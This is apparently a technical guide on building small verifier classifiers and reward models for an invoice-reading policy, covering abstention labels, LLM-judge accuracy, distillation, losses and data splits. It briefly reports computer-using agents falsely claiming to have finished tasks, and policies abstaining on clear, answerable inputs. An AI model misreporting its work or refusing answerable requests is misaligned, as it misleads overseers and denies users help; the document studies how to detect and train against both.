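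The 0.8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 3,000 examples. Both stages were correct in 1,500, only perception was wrong in 750, and only calibration was wrong in the other 750. Half of the examples had ambiguous images. Language models wrote the responses and were instructed to introduce an error into one stage of each faulty response. The labels follow those instructions, so an example would be mislabeled if the language model failed to introduce the error.

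In one example of unwarranted abstention, the user asks which baseball team is in a clear photograph. The spoiled perception step describes the uniforms as too blurry to read, and the calibration step concludes that the team can't be identified. The reply is labeled "false", and so is the perception step, which marks it as the cause of the error. The calibration step is labeled "true" because its conclusion follows from the description.

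Reddy and colleagues removed some shortcuts. They deleted the word "safely" from the requests about ambiguous images, because it might have prompted the model to abstain. They also created those images with three generators, so that the style of one generator wouldn't identify them.

For comparison, a second reward model was trained on the same examples, but with a label only on the last step. Each reward model was then used to train a policy with two billion parameters. GPT-5.4 graded the results with two sets of rules. The first two columns use one set, and the last two use the other, which separates help, abstention because of ambiguity, and failure to answer for another reason.

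| Reward model | Clear images: correct | Ambiguous images: declined because of ambiguity | Ambiguous images: abstained | Clear, safe images: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original policy) | 47.4% | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| label on the last step only | 54.7% | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| label on every step | 54.1% | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |

Labels on every step produced more abstentions on ambiguous images under both sets of rules, and fewer unwarranted abstentions, than labels on the last step alone. They still raised abstention on clear, safe images from almost none under the original policy to about one in twenty. With a larger Gemma policy, labels on every step again increased abstention on ambiguous images, but the gains were smaller. They also led to slightly more unwarranted abstentions than labels on the last step alone (1.76% of clear, safe images against 1.25%).

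The effect of the step labels is harder to judge. The reward model with one label had no effect on ambiguous images under the first rules, but raised abstention by about 51 points under the second. One likely reason is that the second pair of rates, helping and abstaining, adds up to 100% and so leaves out other failures to answer. Reddy and colleagues ran each version only once and didn't check the grades against human judgements. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three models that selected the ambiguous test images.

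An engineer could use the same approach for invoices by having the policy copy the text about payment, state whether that text determines a due date, and then give the final output. This makes responses longer and requires more labels, so it is worthwhile mainly when the engineer can't tell from final outputs why the policy abstains.

### Sufficient evidence that looks insufficient

If every answerable invoice in the training set is clean and short, a classifier may learn that a cluttered invoice justifies `null`. The set therefore also needs hard positives whose evidence is sufficient but difficult to use.

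In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) made examples that separate warranted abstention from confident error while training a system in which a searcher collects documents and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The generator earns a reward for a correct answer if the documents are sufficient, and for abstaining if they aren't. Abstaining is the easier way to earn a reward, because a correct answer requires the generator to both attempt the question and get it right.

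To discourage too much abstention, Park and colleagues added irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient ones. The evidence remained sufficient, so the generator could earn a reward only by answering correctly. Without these examples, the generator more often abstained during training when it should have answered. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was also 2.6 points below the 47.2% it reached with them, even though it wasn't allowed to abstain in those tests.

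They also explain the effect with a simple model in which the generator answers whenever the evidence's difficulty is below a threshold. If all the sufficient evidence in training has difficulty at most *b*, raising the threshold above *b* only makes the generator answer when it should abstain, so the best threshold is *b* or lower. Adding enough sufficient evidence above *b* moves the best threshold above *b*, provided the generator can answer some of those harder cases.

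For invoices, an engineer could attach a delivery note, a packing list or several pages of terms and conditions. The same material should also be added to invoices without a due date, because otherwise the classifier could learn that long documents always contain one. The added material mustn't contradict the invoice, because an order confirmation with a different payment date, for example, might make `null` the right output.

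Park and colleagues checked whether evidence was sufficient mainly by searching the documents for the reference answer. They acknowledge that this can miss paraphrases and accept accidental matches. For example, the search would miss a due date of 30 June if the invoice gave only the payment terms, "30 jours fin de mois". It would also accept an undated invoice whose delivery date happened to match the reference answer. Someone should review a sample of these labels, especially where the answer requires a calculation.

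### When the classifier lacks the facts

The verifier that Liang and colleagues used had a reference explanation, and the reward model that Reddy and colleagues trained had the image. A small classifier without a reference or source document must rely on facts it learned in training. Suppose it has to classify answers about obscure people's birth dates as right or wrong, and half the answers are wrong. If it learned 30% of the dates and does no better than chance on the rest, it will be right about 65% of the time, because 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.65.

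More training examples can teach the classifier only the birth dates they contain, and they may make its errors more systematic. If the classifier can't distinguish correct birth dates from incorrect ones, training will push it to rely on whatever else separates the examples, such as tone or length.

The classifier can sometimes judge an abstention without the answer. For example, it could learn that a particular policy is usually wrong about French payment terms and accept `null` on those invoices. This would work best for broad groups of questions. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs of questions with nearly identical internal representations where one was labeled known to the model and the other unknown. A classifier that reads only the question would probably confuse many such pairs. Even when it correctly predicts that the policy will usually be wrong, it can't recognize the occasional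 right answer.

For the invoice reader, the engineer can test whether the classifier uses the invoice by training a second copy without the invoice. With the balanced set above, and each acceptable reply counted twice, the copy should get about 50% right on new examples. A much higher score means the replies still contain a clue to the label. If the original classifier does no better than the copy, it hasn't learned to use the invoice.

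## How good are labels copied from rule checkers and large judges?

Few teams can afford to have people label every training example, so most train the small classifier (the student) on distilled labels, which come from a rule checker or LLM judge (the teacher). Checkers and judges make different mistakes, and the student learns the ones that follow a pattern.

### What a checker can teach

A rule checker is nearly free to run and always gives the same output the same label, so an engineer can label every output the policy has produced and relabel them all when the schema changes.

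At best, the student reproduces the checker on the requirements that the checker covers. If the extraction code rejects every code fence, all fenced examples get the label "fail", and the student learns to reject fences. The student may differ from the checker on rare outputs. For example, a Python validator might wrongly accept a date followed by a line break. If this happens only three times in 50,000 examples, the student may not learn the exception and might correctly reject such dates. An engineer can't rely on this luck, and the student also makes mistakes of its own.

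The student is more useful for requirements the checker doesn't cover, but the labels for these have to come from another source. Some requirements appear only in the prose instructions, for example that the invoice reader should report the total including tax. The checker accepts any number, so a person or a large judge has to read the invoice and supply the label.

Teaching a reward model to give partial credit also requires graded labels, such as the share of correct fields. If a classifier is trained on pass-or-fail labels, a score of 0.7 means that about 70% of similar outputs passed, not that this output is 70% right.

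The student can also learn to tolerate outputs that the receiving software can repair, such as an object with a comma after its last field. A strict parser fails both these outputs and truncated objects that have lost data. A second program can tell them apart by running the production repair code, validating the result and checking that no values are missing.

Judges can supply many of the labels that checkers can't, but they are a poor substitute where a rule works. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on picking which of two responses followed an instruction better. The judges were QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

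| Method | Worse response breaks only hard constraints | Worse response breaks only soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| code | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The scores are probably so low because each method assesses the two responses separately, and a tie counts as a miss. The judges did especially badly on length and keywords, which a few lines of code can check.

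### How well judges find violations

A teacher also has to detect violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, labelled whether each response followed each constraint. The responses followed 74.6% of the constraints.

The table gives an F1 score for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The human baseline comes from people who had not worked on the benchmark's own labels.

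| Judge | F1 on followed constraints | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| people | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

The first column is a weak measure of a judge's ability. Answering "followed" every time would give a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.85, which is higher than the last two models' scores. (This baseline is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 within each example.) The same strategy would score 0 on violated constraints. A judge could get Gemini's 0.68 there by catching 68% of the violations, if 68% of the violations it reported were real.

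People didn't do perfectly either, partly because some constraints are ambiguous. The benchmark's annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.67 in the first round of labelling, which rose to 0.87 when they cross-checked the labels. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, and were furthest behind people on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation. They also ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, so judge labels will probably get worse as the policy improves.

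*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used newer judges and a third label, "partial", for constraints that a response only partly satisfies. People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints in its 141 instructions "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Always answering "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right only 77.5% of the time.

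Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels, gives a fairer comparison. Always answering "yes" would score 0.31, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.598 and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637. The judges therefore detect some failures, but they also raise false alarms on constraints that the response satisfied. "Partial" was the hardest label, and most judges answered "yes" to partial cases more often than "partial". There were only 33 such cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

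Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges' verdicts were stable by asking each judge the same question five times with random sampling. The verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of constraints for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 35.4% for a small Llama model.

They then made harmless changes with random sampling turned off. Reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 2.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and between 5.6% and 10.5% of the other judges'. Paraphrasing or rearranging the response, in ways that people had confirmed didn't affect the labels, changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

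A stable judge can still be inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning rarely changed its verdict, but 17.8% of its verdicts disagreed with the human labels. It must therefore repeat most of its errors, so asking it again wouldn't reveal them.

### Three students and their teachers

Three projects have trained smaller models on labels like these, and they checked the labels to very different degrees.

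Peng and colleagues wanted a judge of soft constraints that needed less compute to use during reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, running on eight GPUs, took about 180 seconds to score each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, IF-Verifier-7B, on QwQ-32B's judgments.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to decide whether the final answer in a long response matches a reference answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recheck mathematical answers that a rule checker has rejected.

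| | IF-Verifier-7B | xVerify | TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | GPT-4o, with two different prompts | Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini |
| Checks on the labels | none described | people labelled disagreements and harder maths problems | both teachers had to accept an answer; people checked 200 |
| Training examples | about 130,000 | 43,204 | 159,000 |
| Student's parameters | 7 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion | 1.5 billion |

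To train IF-Verifier-7B, Peng and colleagues made 20,000 instructions by adding constraints to existing ones. A language model read an existing response to each original instruction and listed constraints that the response already satisfied, such as its tone. The team took more instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from another public dataset. For each instruction, they sampled a response from one of six models, and QwQ-32B wrote a step-by-step verification. IF-Verifier-7B learned to write these verifications, so it is slower than a classifier that returns only a label.

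The next table shows how well a policy followed instructions after training with each verifier. The untrained verifier is the seven-billion-parameter model before it learned from QwQ. In all three training runs, code checked the hard constraints.

| Verifier for soft constraints | IFEval | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy before reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
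| untrained verifier | 77.1% | 42.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0% | 49.5% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

IF-Verifier-7B matched its teacher, QwQ, on FollowBench and closed about half the gap between the untrained verifier and QwQ on SysBench, but it did slightly worse than the untrained verifier on CFBench. Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep, so the IFEval scores are probably a little high. IF-Verifier-7B took 120 seconds per batch on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time that QwQ used.

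The choice of teacher mattered more than its size. The policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier scored only 76.9% on IFEval, lower than the policy trained with the student that had learned from QwQ. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that QwQ was much better than Qwen2.5-72B at finding violations. But QwQ's F1 on violations was still only 0.455, so the student may have learned to miss the same violations as QwQ. Peng and colleagues report how well the trained policies did, but not how often the student's verdicts were right.

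Chen and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets and chose training examples from them. GPT-4o labelled each example twice, and people labelled the examples where the two verdicts differed and the harder maths problems. People labelled everything in the two test sets. To teach the student to accept unusual formats, Chen and colleagues also rewrote correct answers as equivalent expressions, renumbered multiple-choice options and varied the final sentence.

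| Method | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | F1, maths in new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 97.3% | 96.2% | 86.2% |
| xVerify, 14 billion | 97.2% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% |

On familiar datasets, the smallest student scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, but by only about 28 of 6,122 examples. This is possible because people had corrected some of GPT-4o's labels and because the student was trained on thousands of answer formats. On new datasets, the smallest student scored lower than GPT-4o, with the largest gap in maths. The best rule-based tool, OpenCompass, was about 80% accurate on familiar datasets and 78% on new ones, and handled only two of the four question types.

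All of these methods compared responses with a reference answer, which is far easier than judging whether a response has the right tone. For the invoice reader, xVerify's accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well a student model could match `"INV 2291"` with `"INV-2291"`, but not to how well it could decide whether an invoice gives a due date.

TinyV also starts from a reference answer. Xu and colleagues had a model answer problems from a large maths dataset and kept 226,000 answers that a popular rule checker had rejected. They then asked two language models from different companies to recheck them. Both models accepted 87,000 of them, or 38.5%. Most of these contained ordinary words, unusual formatting or different notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

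The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers. If the checker correctly accepted most of the others, it wrongly rejected only about one correct answer in ten.

Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and found one that was wrong. That is strong evidence that the "correct" labels are reliable, but the check didn't cover answers that one or both teachers had rejected, so some of the "incorrect" labels may be wrong. The researchers added synthetic examples of correct answers in awkward formats, which language models also checked, for a total of 638,000. From these they drew 159,000 training examples, half correct and half incorrect.

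In use, TinyV reviews only the answers that the rule checker rejects, so it can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse. Any wrong answer that the checker accepts still earns a reward. TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training a policy.

Policies trained with TinyV scored higher on average than policies trained with the rule checker alone, by 2.6 points for one base model (54.5% against 51.8%) and 2.8 for another (60.0% against 57.2%). Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from hard-to-verify answers, where scores were 10.0 and 6.4 points higher. On the other three benchmarks, the TinyV policies scored higher in four of six comparisons and lower in two.

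### Using more of the teacher than yes or no

A large judge can do more than choose between two labels. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one in three other ways to train a three-billion-parameter reward model on general preferences, such as which of two responses is more helpful.

First, the teacher repaired the worse response in each pair with as few changes as possible. In one example, a response suggests `L[0]` for the last element of a Python list, and the teacher changes it to `L[-1]`. The original response then works much like a near-miss.

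Second, the teacher scored both responses. The usual loss for pairs, −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function, pushes the student's scores for the better and worse responses ever further apart. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with

loss = ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) − (*s*₁ − *s*₂))²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the student's scores and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the teacher's. If the teacher gives 8 and 5, the student should also leave a gap of 3. A gap of 1 costs (1 − 3)² = 4, and so does a gap of 5.

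Third, the student continued to train on text generation, using the teacher's responses, so that it wouldn't lose its general knowledge of language while learning to score.

The three changes together raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 70.3% with binary labels to 79.5% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and from 71.8% to 80.2% with Qwen3-14B. An older method that also uses the size of the teacher's preference reached only 70.4% with GPT-4o, so scores alone may not help much. On the hardest part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 13.6% to 32.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

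The repairs look most useful for format and abstention. A language model could fix one of the policy's failed invoice outputs, and the validator could confirm that the result complies. The bad output in the pair would then contain a real mistake instead of a synthetic one. The good output would carry traces of the model that edited it, so the set should also include some repaired outputs with a new error added. Graded scores matter less for pass-or-fail requirements.

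### Random and systematic errors

Two teachers can make the same number of mistakes and still produce very different students. Suppose a share *p* of the outputs comply with a requirement. The teacher wrongly fails a share *b* of these, and wrongly passes a share *a* of the outputs that don't comply. The share of outputs with the label "pass" is then

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

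Take 1,000 invoice outputs, of which 800 comply, and a teacher with *b* = 5% and *a* = 30%:

| | Label "pass" | Label "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 compliant outputs | 760 | 40 |
| 200 violations | 60 | 140 |

The observed pass rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%. This is close to the true 80%, even though 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A plausible pass rate is therefore no evidence that the labels are good. The fail labels are rarer and also much less reliable, with 40 of 180 wrong (22%), compared with 60 of the 820 pass labels (7%).

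This hypothetical teacher has an F1 of 0.94 on compliant outputs and 0.74 on violations, about the same as the scores of the people Wen and colleagues tested. A teacher this accurate can still get more than a fifth of its "fail" labels wrong.

If the engineer has estimated *a* and *b* from a hand-labelled sample, the formula also works in reverse:

*p* = (observed pass rate − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65 = 0.80

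The formula corrects the total but can't identify which labels are wrong. What the student learns depends on whether those labels follow a pattern.

Suppose first that the errors are random, so that every violation has the same 30% chance of a wrong label. Training with cross-entropy moves the student's score towards the share of "pass" labels among outputs that it can't tell apart. With enough data, clearly compliant outputs score about 0.95 and clear violations about 0.30. A cut-off of 0.5 sorts both correctly, so the student becomes more accurate than its labels. If there are only nine examples of some kind of violation, there is a 10% chance that most of them have the wrong label. With 101 examples, the chance is below one in 10,000.

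Unequal error rates still affect borderline outputs. If the student can only estimate a probability *r* that an output complies, it learns a score of 0.30 + 0.65*r*, which reaches 0.5 when *r* is 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.5, the student would pass many outputs that are more likely to be violations than not. For this teacher, a score of 0.625 corresponds to even odds of compliance.

Now suppose the same teacher's errors are systematic. All 60 violations it passes have the total in quotation marks, and all 40 compliant outputs it fails have `null` as the due date. Every number in the table stays the same. But quoted totals are now always labeled as passing, so the student learns to accept them, and more data only makes it more confident. It also learns to reject some or all correct abstentions, depending on how many other `null` outputs the teacher passed.

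Real judges make both random and systematic errors. Repeated sampling helps to separate them because a majority vote removes mainly the random ones. Wen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure how well constraint verdicts ranked responses. Taking a majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. More votes did not improve either model further, so most of their errors seem to be systematic.

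A second teacher can catch systematic errors if it has different weaknesses. If two judges each pass 30% of violations, only 9% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 30% will when they make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is no extra evidence that a label is right. This is a good reason to use models from different companies, as Xu and colleagues did. Asking one model twice with different prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, mostly catches unstable verdicts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, changing the prompt altered far fewer verdicts than the judges got wrong.

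### An order for labelling

For the invoice reader, these results suggest using the cheapest reliable teacher for each question and saving people's time for the cases that need it:

1. Use the checker wherever it is decisive. No judge should overrule the parser or the validator on format, provided that someone has confirmed that the rules match the instruction.

2. Ask a judge about the remaining requirements, one criterion at a time. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, GLM-4.6 ranked responses much better when it gave a verdict on each constraint (0.422) than when it compared whole responses (0.270). Reasoning helped too, and turning it off lowered the first score to 0.284. To save time, Peng and colleagues asked QwQ for a single verdict on all the soft constraints together. If a judge is right about each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently, it is right about all five only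 59% of the time. For the due date, the judge should first say whether the invoice determines one, and then what it is. A program can compare that date with the output.

3. Send disagreements to people. Some rules are informative without being decisive, such as a search for "due" or "payable" near a date. The engineer can run both the rule and the judge on these questions and have a person settle the cases where they differ. If they disagree on 8% of 10,000 invoices, that leaves 800 to check. At 19 seconds each, the rate at which Ferguson and colleagues' annotators worked, this takes a little over four hours.

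4. Have people label a random sample of the agreements as well, because errors that the rule and the judge share won't appear among the disagreements. The sample should include plenty of passes, where missed violations end up. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the engineer should fix the rule or the judge's question and relabel the whole set. Correcting only the sampled examples would leave the pattern in place for the student to learn.

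## How should the classifier be trained and tested?

Each training example pairs a label with a text, and the text has to contain everything the label depends on. The invoice reader's format classifier needs the schema, the output, and any format rules that appear only in the instruction. A classifier that judges abstention also needs the invoice. The engineer should keep these parts in a fixed order with a heading above each, so the classifier can distinguish a date in the invoice from a date in the output.

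### Inputs that don't fit

Every model has a maximum input length. BERT, the 2018 model that popularized small text classifiers, accepts at most 512 tokens, and ModernBERT, a later model of the same kind, accepts 8,192. Training code often cuts longer inputs without warning, usually by dropping the end.

After an example is truncated, its label may no longer match the text. Suppose the invoice comes last in the input and gives its due date on the third page. Without that page, a correct date looks invented, but the label still marks it as right. Enough examples like this teach the classifier to accept dates that don't appear in the document. If the output comes last, truncation can remove its closing brace, and the classifier learns to pass broken JSON.

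The engineer should count tokens before training and either leave out examples that exceed the model's token limit or choose a model with a higher limit. The reward code should also count tokens, and return an error instead of a verdict when an input is too long.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to the input affect large models that judge whether computer-using agents completed their tasks. The judges read an agent's thoughts and actions along with its last few screenshots. Removing the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Choosing different screenshots changed 5–7% of the verdicts but moved accuracy by less than half a point, because the new errors and the corrections nearly cancelled out. An engineer who changes the input format should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as overall accuracy,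 since each verdict becomes a reward.

### Two ways to produce a score

An encoder reads the whole text at once, so its representation of each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. To turn an encoder into a classifier, the engineer usually adds a head, a small new layer that converts the encoder's representation of the text into a single number, *z*. The logistic function σ then turns *z* into a probability:

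*q* = σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A small generative model reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Its prompt can end with "Does the output satisfy the schema? Answer yes or no." The score comes from the numbers that the model gives to the two answers:

*q* = σ(*z*(yes) − *z*(no))

The reward code should read *q* directly rather than sample a word from the model. With sampling, a *q* of 0.7 would produce "no" 30% of the time, so identical outputs would sometimes earn different rewards. The model shouldn't explain its verdict first unless doing so makes the verdict much more accurate, because each extra token takes another step of computation.

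A new head starts with random weights, while a pretrained model's weights already encode some of what "yes" and "no" mean after a question. This may be why Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, got poor results from encoders with a head and much better ones when the encoder filled in a blank instead. The input contained an instruction, two responses, and the words "The better option is choice" followed by the blank, which the encoder filled with 0 or 1. Pan gives no figures for this comparison.

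Pan trained ModernBERT encoders to choose the better response on chat, reasoning (maths and code) and safety, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one encoder per subject | 400 million | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| one encoder per subject | 150 million | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| one encoder for all subjects | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
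| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

The larger specialists matched a model 175 times their size on reasoning and came within four points of it on safety, but trailed it by 11 points on chat. Fine-tuning on conversations beforehand raised the chat score to 83.9%. The encoder trained on all three subjects did worse on average than the 150-million-parameter specialists, which favours training one specialist per type of constraint.

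The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model isn't quite fair, as Pan acknowledges, because the encoders received both responses together, while RewardBench normally requires a separate score for each. Choosing between two responses also doesn't establish whether either one complies. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 64 outputs would take 2,016 comparisons. An engineer could instead give the encoder one output and have it fill the blank with "yes" or "no", though Pan didn't test this.

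Pan's results also don't include a generative model of the same size, so they don't show which type is better. Training both takes little compute, so they can be compared on the same data. An encoder is a sensible first choice for one fixed schema and short invoices, while a generative model may handle varied instructions better.

### Pass-or-fail loss and pairwise loss

The usual loss for a pass-or-fail label is binary cross-entropy, which for one output is −log *q* if the label is "pass" and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "fail". The pairwise loss, −log σ(*z*(better) − *z*(worse)), depends only on the difference between two scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats σ of the difference as the probability that the first output is better.

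A low pairwise loss doesn't guarantee that any threshold will separate good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| | Compliant output | Broken output | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| dated invoice | 3 | 1 | 0.13 |
| undated invoice | −1 | −3 | 0.13 |

A classifier trained with a pairwise loss can rank two pairs correctly yet score the compliant output in one pair at −1 and the broken output in the other at 1. Any threshold low enough to pass the compliant output then also passes the broken one. Binary cross-entropy gives each of these outputs a loss of 1.31, so training pushes the compliant output's score above zero and the broken output's score below it. This makes binary cross-entropy the better choice when the reward is an absolute pass or fail.

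GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt, so it could use the raw pairwise scores without a threshold. But when every output in a group complies, raw scores can train the policy on differences that may mean nothing. For example, scores of 3.2, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.8 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for all four outputs and cause no update.

Malik and colleagues test for this with 102 prompts that have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. The same test works for invoices, using several compliant outputs that differ only in spacing or key order.

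Pairwise training can still help with near-misses. In experiments on maths steps by Agrawal and colleagues, the combination that reduced wrong passes most included pairwise training. An engineer could train on both losses together and choose the threshold afterwards, though this needs its own test.

A general reward model is a poor substitute for either kind of training. One test by Malik and colleagues has 160 prompts, each with a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". Only one of the four responses to each prompt complies. The highest-scoring model in their main results picked the compliant response 66.3% of the time, although it scored 98.4% on a test of picking the on-topic response.

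### What goes into the training mix

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to compare a response with a reference answer. Their 96,832 training examples came from three sources:

- The base set has 54,420 examples from a pool of more than 1.3 million model responses. Liu and colleagues dropped the easy ones, on which three smaller models agreed, and kept those where DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave the same verdict under several prompts.
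- The error-driven set has 24,294 synthetic examples. Experts reviewed about 5,000 cases and wrote down why verifiers got them wrong. Liu and colleagues grouped these reasons and used DeepSeek-V3 to generate new examples of each kind.
- The formula set has 18,118 examples that present a correct answer in another form, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. A computer algebra program checked that the forms were equivalent.

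In the invoice reader's terms, the error-driven set provides difficult cases based on known mistakes, and the formula set provides hard positives. Liu and colleagues tested what each one added to the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| base set | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| base and formula sets | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| base and error-driven sets | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| all three | 87.5% | 83.4% |

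Each addition helped, but together they raised accuracy by 3.5 points, less than the 5.1-point sum of their separate gains, so the model probably learned some of the same things from each. They also made the training set 78% larger. Without a run that added the same number of ordinary examples, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the type of data and how much from the amount. Liu and colleagues didn't vary the proportions either, so their results don't show whether 56%, 25% and 19% is the best mix.

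The test was also easier than it could have been, because the error patterns Liu and colleagues used in training came from annotators' notes on the same benchmark, although they kept the benchmark's examples out of training. On another team's benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter model was 88.1% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the best version of xVerify, so at least some of the model's ability carries over.

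An off-the-shelf answer verifier like this can't judge abstention. Under the labelling rules, a response is incorrect if it calls the question unanswerable and invalid if it asks for more information. Invalid is a third label that also covers truncated and repetitive responses. A verifier that follows these rules would not reward a warranted `null` unless the engineer handled abstentions separately.

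The training prompts should match those the policy will receive. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found much worse results when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy or started from a different base model. These reward models scored general preferences, so the effect may be smaller for a narrow format check. Still, using the policy's own instructions and invoices takes no extra work.

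### Training on the classifier's own mistakes

Developers can use the first version of a classifier to find the training examples that the next version needs. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of judges for computer-using agents, this way. The judges have 9 and 35 billion parameters, more than a small classifier has, but the method doesn't depend on model size.

Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on about 97,000 examples that several strong judges had labelled the same way. The remaining errors were often false acceptances, where the model accepted an agent's false claim to have finished a task. They then collected about 3,100 cases, mostly false acceptances where the model's most likely verdict was wrong but random sampling sometimes produced the right one. They added some ordinary successes so that the model wouldn't learn to reject everything, and trained it further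 with GRPO.

The table shows the results of both stages together for the smaller model. The hard set consists mainly of cases on which the human annotators disagreed.

| | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard set: successes accepted | Hard set: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage. According to Sun and colleagues, training on the mined cases barely changed how well the model separated successes from failures overall. It mainly made the model stricter, so it caught more failures but also rejected more successes. If a classifier returns a probability, raising the threshold makes it stricter without more training, so the engineer should try that first. Mining is more useful when the classifier keeps passing one kind of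 error, such as quoted totals, at any reasonable threshold.

Someone has to check the labels of mined examples, because the search also finds labelling mistakes. Suppose 10,000 outputs are labelled "fail", but 100 of them actually comply. If the classifier passes 3% of the true failures and 95% of the compliant outputs, the search returns 297 real false acceptances and 95 compliant outputs with the wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises from 1% in the original set to 24% in the mined set, and training on them would teach the classifier to reject compliant outputs.

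### Splitting the data

A random split makes edited data too easy. If the good output for the dated invoice is in the training set and a copy without `currency` is in the test set, the classifier has already seen nearly the whole test example. All edits of one seed should therefore go on the same side of the split. The engineer can then leave out larger groups, one at a time, to find out what the classifier relies on:

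| Left out of training | What a large drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| every example with certain schemas | The classifier memorized the fields of the other schemas. |
| every error from certain mutation operators | The classifier recognizes particular edits. |
| every output from one generating model | The classifier depends on the style of the other models. |

A final test should hold out all three at once. If the classifier will only handle the one invoice schema, the engineer can hold out whole suppliers instead.

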